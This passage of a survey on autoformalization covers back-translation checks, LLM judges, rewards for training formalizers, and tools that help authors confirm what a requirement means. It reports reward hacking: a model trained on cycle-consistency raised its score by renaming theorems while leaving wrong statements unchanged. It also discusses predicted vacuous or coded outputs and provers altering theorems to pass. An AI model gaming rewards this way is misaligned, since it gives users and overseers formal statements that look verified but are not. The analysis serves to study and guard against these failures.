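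### Making training pairs

Jiang and colleagues used this asymmetry to build a dataset called MMA. GPT-4 translated about 244,000 Isabelle theorems and 88,000 Lean theorems into English for roughly $3,500. They trained the open model LLaMA 33B on the pairs in reverse, from English to formal. Machine translation researchers had long done the same for pairs of human languages with little parallel text. The method tolerates GPT-4's mistakes fairly well because they are all in the input, while the formal statements the model learns to write come from real libraries.

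Two experts then assessed the model's formalizations of 100 problems. They found 16% of the Isabelle statements and 18% of the Lean statements acceptable with at most trivial corrections, compared with none before training. Models trained on only one of the two languages reached 6% to 11%.

MMA involves no round trip, since nobody formalized the English again or compared it with anything. Jiang and colleagues describe the English as a noisy approximation that often omits or loosens parts of the formal statement. A model trained to turn this English back into formal statements would learn to add conditions that its input doesn't mention. That helps when the English leaves out x₁ ≠ x₂, but it could also teach the model to repair a faulty requirement silently.

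A round-trip check could miss one of the trained model's mistakes. The requirement began "Let p be an odd prime" and then characterized the primitive roots modulo p. The model named its lemma `let_p_odd_prime` but stated only the conclusion, with no assumption about p. The name has no logical effect in Isabelle, so the lemma is about any p. But a back-translator that reads the name could easily write "let p be an odd prime", and the round trip would then pass.

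### Filtering a dataset

Lean Workbook, a 2024 collection of problems from an online competition forum, was an early large dataset built with a filter of this kind. Its makers formalized the problems with a model they had trained themselves, and *FormaRL* (2025) puts the number of pairs left after filtering at 25,200. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FMC*, adapted the pipeline to olympiad problems and had one model, DeepSeek-R1, do all the translating and judging:

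1. DeepSeek-R1 translates a problem into Lean, five separate times.
2. Lean checks that each translation compiles.
3. DeepSeek-R1 translates the Lean back into English.
4. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two English versions, including their conditions and goals, and gives a short reason for its verdict.
5. If a translation fails either check, the error message or the reason goes into a prompt for a second attempt.

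Xie and colleagues started with 4,798 problems. Lean accepted a translation for 4,481 of them, and a translation also passed the comparison for 3,922. The resulting 81.74% is the share of problems for which DeepSeek-R1 approved at least one of its own translations, although they call it formalization accuracy.

A smaller test shows what that approval is worth. Of DeepSeek-R1's translations of 100 problems, 58 compiled. Xie and colleagues compared three models' verdicts with labels that seem to come from their own manual analysis. These counts follow from their published precision and recall:

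| Judge of the two English texts | Accepted (of 58) | Faithful among those accepted | Unfaithful ones rejected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 32 (55%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 30 (70%) | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 24 (77%) | 19 |

Filtering with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge raised the share of faithful translations from 55% to 70% and discarded only two good translations, but it kept half of the bad ones. GPT-4o-mini was stricter, leaving a smaller set with a higher share of faithful translations. All three judges compared the same kind of back-translation, so the results depend heavily on the choice of judge.

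More than 70% of the final dataset may be clean, because the 100 problems included geometry problems, which Xie and colleagues later removed. One geometry translation passed every check even though it didn't require the triangle's angles to add up to 180° and left out half of what the problem asked for.

However, the pipeline gives each problem several chances, which, as with Clover's repeated attempts, also helps wrong translations pass. In one experiment, going from one sample to five raised the number of problems that passed from 34 to 52 out of 57. Some of those 18 extra problems will have had a correct translation on a later try and others a wrong one that passed by chance, but the pass rate doesn't show how many of each. The second attempt makes this worse because its prompt includes the judge's objection, and the model can remove what the judge objected to without fixing the meaning.

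Some recent pipelines skip the back-translation and judge the pair directly. *RePro* (2026) asks a language model three times whether a problem and its Lean version agree, and keeps the pair only if all three answers are yes. The repetition adds little, because the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely next word, and the three answers will nearly always be the same. *RePro* describes this step as a filter, not a proof of equivalence, and adds a more reliable check, which requires that Lean accept a proof of the statement and that the answer in it match the one the problem asks for.

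How clean the data must be depends on its purpose. Wu and colleagues had Codex formalize 3,908 competition problems without checking that the results preserved the meaning. Judging by their sample, about three-quarters were imperfect. They trained a theorem prover on the proofs it found for these statements, and its success rate on a standard test rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. A prover can learn from a correct proof even when the theorem misstates the original problem, so its improvement is no evidence that the statements were faithful. But a model that learns to formalize from the same pairs would learn the errors too.

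### Choosing among candidates

In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) use back-translation to pick the best of ten formalizations. In one example, the problem is to multiply 0.666… by 6, which gives 4. GPT-4 correctly wrote the recurring decimal as 2/3 in two attempts, but in others it wrote 0.66 or 0.6666, which makes the statement false.

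Their method gives each candidate two scores. For agreement, automated provers test which candidates have equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions, and a candidate's score is the share of the ten in its group. For similarity, a model back-translates the candidate, and the score is the cosine between the embeddings of the back-translation and the requirement. Each score is divided by its total over all ten candidates, giving a and s, and the method picks the candidate with the highest value of

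½ log a + ½ log s.

The two scores miss different errors. The provers count "4 = 4" as equivalent to the correct formalization because two-thirds of 6 is 4, but the similarity score falls because the back-translation omits the recurring decimal. Embeddings, however, are poor at detecting changed numbers, which the provers catch reliably.

This table gives the percentage of problems for which the method's first choice was correct, with GPT-4 as the formalizer:

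| How the candidate was chosen | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own ranking | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| Similarity of the back-translation | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Agreement between candidates | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Both | 45.3 | 43.6 |

MATH and miniF2F are collections of competition problems. The MATH column is the better evidence because people checked the results. For miniF2F, provers tested whether the chosen statement was equivalent to a reference. That test is close to what the agreement score measures, so it probably favours that score. On MATH, back-translation added 2 points by itself and 3.3 when combined with agreement. A perfect selector would have gained between 19.5 and 26.5 points over a single attempt, so these methods missed most of the possible improvement.

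### Rewarding the round trip

A selector can only choose from what a model already writes. A reward changes what it writes. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a student project at Stanford, trained a small model with 2 billion parameters to formalize English in Lean, and a second model to translate Lean into English. The second model then stayed fixed. For a requirement s and a formalization y, the reward was the similarity between the requirement and the back-translation:

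r(y, s) = cos(e(s), e(g(y)))

Here g is the back-translator and e gives the embedding of a text. For each of 7,700 requirements, the formalizer wrote eight versions. Training made a version more likely if its reward was above the average for the eight, and less likely if it was below. The size of the push was

(r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

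Average similarity, which was the training reward, rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on 700 held-out problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench. These gains show that training raised the reward, but they don't show that the Lean became more faithful. Nobody judged the statements, and compiling wasn't part of the reward. The only measure that used reference Lean was how well the model predicted it, and that got very slightly worse.

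Shebzukhov published examples, which make it possible to see where some of the gain came from. In these three, the formula is the same before and after training with the reward. Apart from some opening lines that set up notation, only the theorem's name changed:

| Requirement, in short | Name before | Name after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every k ≥ 0 is a² + b² − c² for some 0 < a < b < c | `prove` | `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` | 0.718 → 1.000 |
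| A formula for a sum of binomial coefficients | `Nat.choose_sum` | `sum_of_binomial_coefficients` | 0.311 → 0.923 |
| No sequence of compact sets of rationals has a certain property | `prove` | `no_sequence_of_compact_sets_of_rational_numbers` | 0.205 → 0.832 |

The back-translator repeated the Lean code instead of translating it when the names were short, but wrote English when they were long. In the first example, its English matched the requirement word for word, and Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how much of the average gain came from names.

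A name can matter so much because the formula for the push divides by σ, which removes the size of the difference between scores. Suppose all eight versions have the same logic and one has a more helpful name. If that version scores 1.00 and the others score 0.72, the push in its favour is about 2.6. If it scores only 0.74 and the others still score 0.72, the push is still about 2.6. Whenever the eight versions agree in meaning, right or wrong, the training signal comes entirely from differences in wording.

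Training with this reward also left real errors uncorrected. One PutnamBench problem is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d > 1/1983³ for positive integers a, b, c and d with a + c ≤ 1982 and a/b + c/d < 1. The model made all the variables natural numbers, and Lean rounds division of natural numbers down. Under the problem's assumption, both fractions then become 0, as does 1/1983³, so the theorem says only that 1 > 0. The formalization scored 0.590 before training and 0.988 after, with the same fault but a new theorem name and clearer names for its assumptions.

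Another requirement says that the area of a right triangle with whole-number sides is never a perfect square. The trained model wrote the area as `1/2 * a * b` with integer sides. Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, so the area is always 0. Because 0 is a perfect square, the formal statement is false, but it scored 0.952. The reference formalization in the dataset has the same error.

Shebzukhov also trained a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, on the same pairs but without the reward. On PutnamBench it averaged 0.548, compared with the small model's 0.422 at the same stage. But its published outputs are English discussions of the problem rather than Lean, and the back-translator continued them in English. On four of the problems these outputs scored between 0.598 and 0.758, while the small model's Lean scored between 0.090 and 0.590. A model that stays in English has an advantage under this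 reward because it never has to translate the requirement's words into logic.

Shebzukhov proposes adding Lean's compiler to the reward and replacing embeddings with a stronger test of equivalence. The compiler would reject the English discussions but would not solve the problem with names. A simpler fix for that is to replace every name with something like `foo` before back-translation, as Sun and colleagues did when testing Clover.

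### Ways of gaming the reward that are still predictions

Shebzukhov warns that a model could also earn a high score by writing Lean statements that are consistent but empty. The fractions example shows that such statements can score well, but it doesn't show that the reward produces them, because the fault was there before the reward. A reward for compiling would not discourage them, since an empty statement compiles as easily as any other.

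Vague prose is another likely problem. If the back-translator were trained along with the formalizer, the two could settle on descriptions such as "the quantity satisfies the stated bound", which a lenient judge would accept for many different requirements. They could also develop a private code in which variable names encode the requirement. Keeping the back-translator fixed, as Shebzukhov did, prevents it from learning to do either. The formalizer can still find inputs that the fixed translator happens to describe well, as with the theorem names.

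### Rewarding a judge's verdict instead

Other systems drop the back-translation and reward the verdict of a direct judge. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, first built a dataset of about 367,000 pairs, each of which had compiled and satisfied a judge within three rounds of correction. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it, then continued with a reward on 3,000 harder problems:

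r(x, y) = 1 if y compiles and the judge finds that it matches x, and 0 otherwise.

They removed requirements that had several reasonable formalizations, since a yes-or-no reward makes little sense for those. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight attempts passed, averaged over six benchmarks:

| | Compiles | Compiles and passes the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
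| Before the reward | 84.4 | 66.5 |
| After the reward | 88.1 | 72.4 |

Roughly half of the 5.8-point gain in the last column can come from compiling more often. If compiling problems had passed the consistency check at the same rate as before, the figure would have risen to 69.4. The largest improvement, from 25% to 37%, was on the hardest benchmark, in advanced algebra.

This reward avoids some problems with the round trip. English discussions get no reward because they don't compile, and two versions that both satisfy the judge get the same reward even if their wording differs. But the judge reads the names and comments in the Lean text, so a formalizer might still satisfy it by copying the requirement into a comment. *FormaRL* also rewards a formalization only if it compiles and a model finds it consistent, but it strips the comments first.

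The judge still misses some errors. If it never catches formal statements in which division wrongly rounds down, a formalizer that writes them gets full reward every time. Checking is much easier when both texts are formal, as *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) illustrates. To stop its prover from cheating, for example by altering the theorem it was supposed to prove, a program compares the syntax trees of the original statement and the proved one. The same system has to rely on a model to check a formalization against its English problem.

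Generating more candidates to find one that a judge accepts has a similar effect to training on the judge's verdicts. *FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses up to 100 model calls per problem to write, combine and repair Lean statements. It found at least one statement that the judge accepted for 84.9% of ProofNet problems and 58.0% of a set of combinatorics problems. The program treats statements that differ only in names as duplicates, so renaming doesn't help. But a hundred calls give the judge many chances to accept a wrong statement. Because the verdicts come from a language model, Lu and colleagues also audited some of the results by hand.

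Research on mathematical answers suggests a way to use agreement without rewarding it directly. A model without an answer key can be trained to give whichever answer it gives most often, but this reinforces common mistakes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the most common answer only as a candidate, and rewards it if Lean verifies it. If Lean can't, that answer is penalized and the training signal comes from the other answers. The trained models' first-attempt accuracy was comparable to that of models trained with the true answers.

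That guarantee again depends on a faithful formalization of the problem, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They expect imperfect formalizations mainly to prevent answers from being verified. But if a formalization is empty, for example because it reduces to "1 is greater than 0" whatever the proposed answer is, Lean will verify a wrong answer and the model will be rewarded for it.

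## How can a person use a back-translation to settle what was meant?

A program that filters thousands of training pairs has to guess what an ambiguous requirement means, but a person writing a single requirement can choose the meaning if a tool can make the options clear. Making them clear is hard because the writer may know a lot about aircraft or parental leave and nothing about temporal logic.

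### Editing a formula phrase by phrase

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) breaks the back-translation into small pieces. A language model translates a sentence into linear temporal logic and lists pairs, each with a phrase from the sentence and the part of the formula it became. The user edits, adds or deletes pairs, and the model translates the sentence again with the corrected pairs in its prompt. The model runs several times, and the interface shows the most common version of each pair, with the alternatives in a drop-down menu.

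One of their test sentences is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The model's formula required b exactly two steps after a, but the sentence's writer meant b to hold either together with a or one step later. The researchers changed the formula for "b must hold in the next two steps" to `b | X b`, where the bar means "or" and `X` means "at the next step", and the model then produced the intended formula. Many people would read the sentence in a third way, with b holding at both of the next two steps. If b holds both one step and two steps after a, the rule is satisfied under all three readings, so the most natural example of the rule doesn't help a person choose between them.

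Five experts supplied 36 sentences they thought would be difficult for a neural translator, along with the formulas they intended. OpenAI's Codex, a 2022 model, translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after at most three rounds of editing. A current model would probably need fewer corrections. The researchers did the editing themselves and had the experts' formulas for comparison, so the result shows that correcting a pair usually corrects the formula, but not that an author would notice which pair was wrong. The researchers also didn't compare editing with writing the formula by hand.

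Pairs also make it hard to see how the phrases fit together. The model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as "a and b always hold", where the only mistake is in the word that joins a and b. The correction pairs "b holds as well" with `-> b`, which only somebody who knows the notation would think of. In another example, the user adds brackets to settle how to group "a holds until b holds or always a holds". But "(a until b) or always a" and "a until (b or always a)" are true of exactly the same runs, so the brackets don't change the meaning.

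### How well people judge a paraphrase

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found that people were not significantly more accurate when shown English instead of formulas. They showed 62 people maps for a game of capture the flag, each with a specification of the plans that one team might follow. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The specifications were presented as formulas, decision trees, or English produced by translating each symbol.

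Participants preferred the English but were right only 45% of the time overall. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. When a specification allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

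This task is harder than comparing two sentences, because participants had to work out what the rules implied. But an author reading the back-translation of a weak contract has a similar problem, because they have to notice something bad that the text allows.

In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, required some participants to draw example paths before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that met a specification to call it valid, or one losing path that met it to call it invalid. Accuracy was 66% for this group, 67% for a group that also learned whether their paths met the specification, and 62% for people who drew nothing. These differences were not significant, but with only about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Three winning paths don't show that every path meeting the specification wins, and although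 one losing path is enough to show that the specification is invalid, participants had to find that path themselves.

### Choosing between runs

If a tool has two candidate formulas, it can compute a run on which they differ. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built ARTEMIS to do this. Two of them had worked on nl2spec, but they now argue that checking even part of a formula can be as hard as writing it. Users of ARTEMIS therefore never have to read one:

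1. A language model splits the requirement into phrases and writes several versions of each phrase in a restricted English such as NASA's FRETish.
2. The user confirms that the phrases leave nothing out and add nothing.
3. For each phrase, ARTEMIS finds a short run that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects the run, and ARTEMIS discards the candidates that disagree with the answer.
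4. When no run can separate the remaining candidates, ARTEMIS goes on to the next phrase.

One requirement, from the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, says that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. It doesn't make clear when the pull-up command should start or how long it should last. The model wrote nine candidates for this phrase, including "immediately", "at the next step" and "eventually":

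| Pull-up command | Immediately | At the next step | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, then off for good | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Off, on, then off for good | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Off, off, on, then off for good | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

These runs contain only the pull-up command, because ARTEMIS derives a separate formula for each phrase. A run for the whole requirement would also have to include the sensors, the pilot and any failures.

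ARTEMIS looks for the run t that maximizes

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t).

If each question eliminates half the remaining candidates, narrowing n candidates to one takes about log₂ n questions, or 10 for a thousand. In the pull-up example, three answers reduce nine candidates to one, while LTLTalk, an older tool that compares two candidates at a time, could need eight. But if no run satisfies more than one candidate, a question may eliminate only one.

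Mendoza and colleagues tested this on 218 requirements for ventilators, robots, aircraft and other systems, with up to 1,000 candidates for each. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 runs for any requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average difference was much smaller, with LTLTalk needing about 1.7 times as many runs.

However, the user in this comparison was a program that accepted exactly the runs an expert's formula allowed. A real author will sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer eliminates the intended formula. If an author answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of answering 11 in a row correctly is 57%.

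The intended formula may also be missing from the list. For 14% of the requirements, the model wrote no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added the experts' formulas before comparing the tools. Without those additions, an author could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula. If the answers eliminated every candidate, the author would at least know that something was wrong.

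Without such a list, labelling runs as accepted or rejected can't always identify a formula. ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, study what a finite set of labelled examples can convey. Suppose an author means "the pull-up happens eventually" and accepts several runs, in which the latest pull-up starts at step 40. "The pull-up happens within 40 steps" also fits every label, and more examples only raise the step limit.

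An author might also reject a run because it could never happen, which reveals nothing about the rule. The search method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) can avoid this by using a model of the environment to return only runs that are possible in it.

### Three ways to show the same mistake

Suppose a shop's requirement is "Delivery is free if the order comes to at least £50 after any discount", and the contract is:

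```
ensures freeDelivery <==> total > 50
```

Here `total` is the price before any discount. The contract has two mistakes, because it ignores the discount and excludes an order of exactly £50. A tool could show the author any of these:

| What the author sees | What the author has to do | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase: "Delivery is free exactly when the total is more than £50." | Compare every condition with the requirement and notice any that are missing | The discount, because "total" could mean the price after it |
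| Named discrepancy: "The requirement uses the price after discounts, but the contract uses the price before them." | Decide whether the difference matters | The £50 boundary, if the model that compared the texts overlooked it |
| Concrete case: "An order costs £55 before a £10 discount. Should delivery be free?" | Answer yes or no | The £50 boundary, if every candidate formula excludes it |

The concrete case is the easiest to answer, but to find it the tool needs a second candidate, such as `total - discount > 50`. When the author answers no, the tool keeps the second candidate, which still charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A literal paraphrase of that candidate, "more than £50 after the discount", would give the author a chance to notice this. It therefore makes sense to use concrete cases to choose between candidates and then show a literal paraphrase of the remaining one.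 Monty already asks programmers about concrete cases, claimcheck names discrepancies, and ProofRover translates its repaired specification into prose.

The best evidence that concrete cases help people comes from ordinary programming. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, evaluated TiCoder, a tool that shows users tests on which candidate programs produce different results. In Lahiri's example, the task is to find the elements that two lists share, and the user establishes that the result should contain no duplicates by rejecting one test.

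Fifteen programmers, most of them doctoral students, had to pick the correct Python program from a set of suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without tests. When they first judged two tests by answering yes or no, and the tool removed the programs that didn't match their answers, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no tests.

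One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who was offered 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. Recognizing a right answer was easier than producing one, although Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it.

Part of the improvement came from the study's design, because the researchers had chosen tests that would remove one or two wrong programs, leaving participants fewer to read. The participants were also choosing between programs rather than specifications. None of these studies compares a paraphrase, a named discrepancy and a concrete case for the same wrong contract.

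### What current tools show their users

Amazon's coding tool Kiro turns a request into written requirements before it writes any code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional step that looks for ambiguity by having a language model formalize each requirement several times. A solver groups the formulas that are equivalent, and Kiro measures how much they disagree by their entropy. In its usual form, with p₁ to pₖ as the shares of formulas in the k groups, this is

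−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ).

The entropy is 0 when all ten formulas are equivalent, 0.97 when they split six and four between two meanings, and 3.32 when all ten have different meanings. If the entropy is low, Kiro uses the most common formula. If it is high, somebody has to reword the requirement. If it is in between, Kiro finds where the two most common formulas differ and asks the user about the difference. For a requirement to "remove the record" of a property, for example, the user chooses between erasing the record and hiding it while keeping it for audits.

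The user sees a back-translation of the difference between two formulas, but not the formulas themselves. This back-translation is much shorter than two full paraphrases. However, if the model misreads the requirement in the same way every time, the entropy is 0 and Kiro doesn't prompt the user about ambiguity.

Kiro also generates situations that the requirements allow or forbid and presents some of them to the user as questions. A language model selects those that look surprising given the feature's purpose, so the user never sees a wrong result that the model does not flag. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, users can choose a suggested fix, write their own answer or dismiss the question, and Kiro then updates the written requirements. They can also let a language model answer for them, but the model is then guessing their intent again.

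Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses concrete cases in a service that checks chatbots' answers against rules extracted from a company's documents. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a policy granting parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. The service might show a full-time employee who has worked there for three months and is eligible for leave. The user marks this as wrong and explains why in English, and the service proposes a change to the rules for the user to review. The service generates only cases that the rules allow, so it never shows a situation they wrongly rule out. Kiro's questions about forbidden situations can expose those errors.

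AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) explains that users can also review each rule alongside content from the original document, much as nl2spec pairs phrases with parts of a formula. A separate AWS report gives scores for how accurately the rules represent the document and how much of it they cover. A low coverage score could alert somebody to a missing rule, which they would not find by reviewing the existing rules one at a time.

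claimcheck is closer to an ordinary round trip, but Amster and colleagues measured only how often its verdicts were right, not whether programmers who read them corrected their specifications. The Kiro and AWS documents report no tests with users either.
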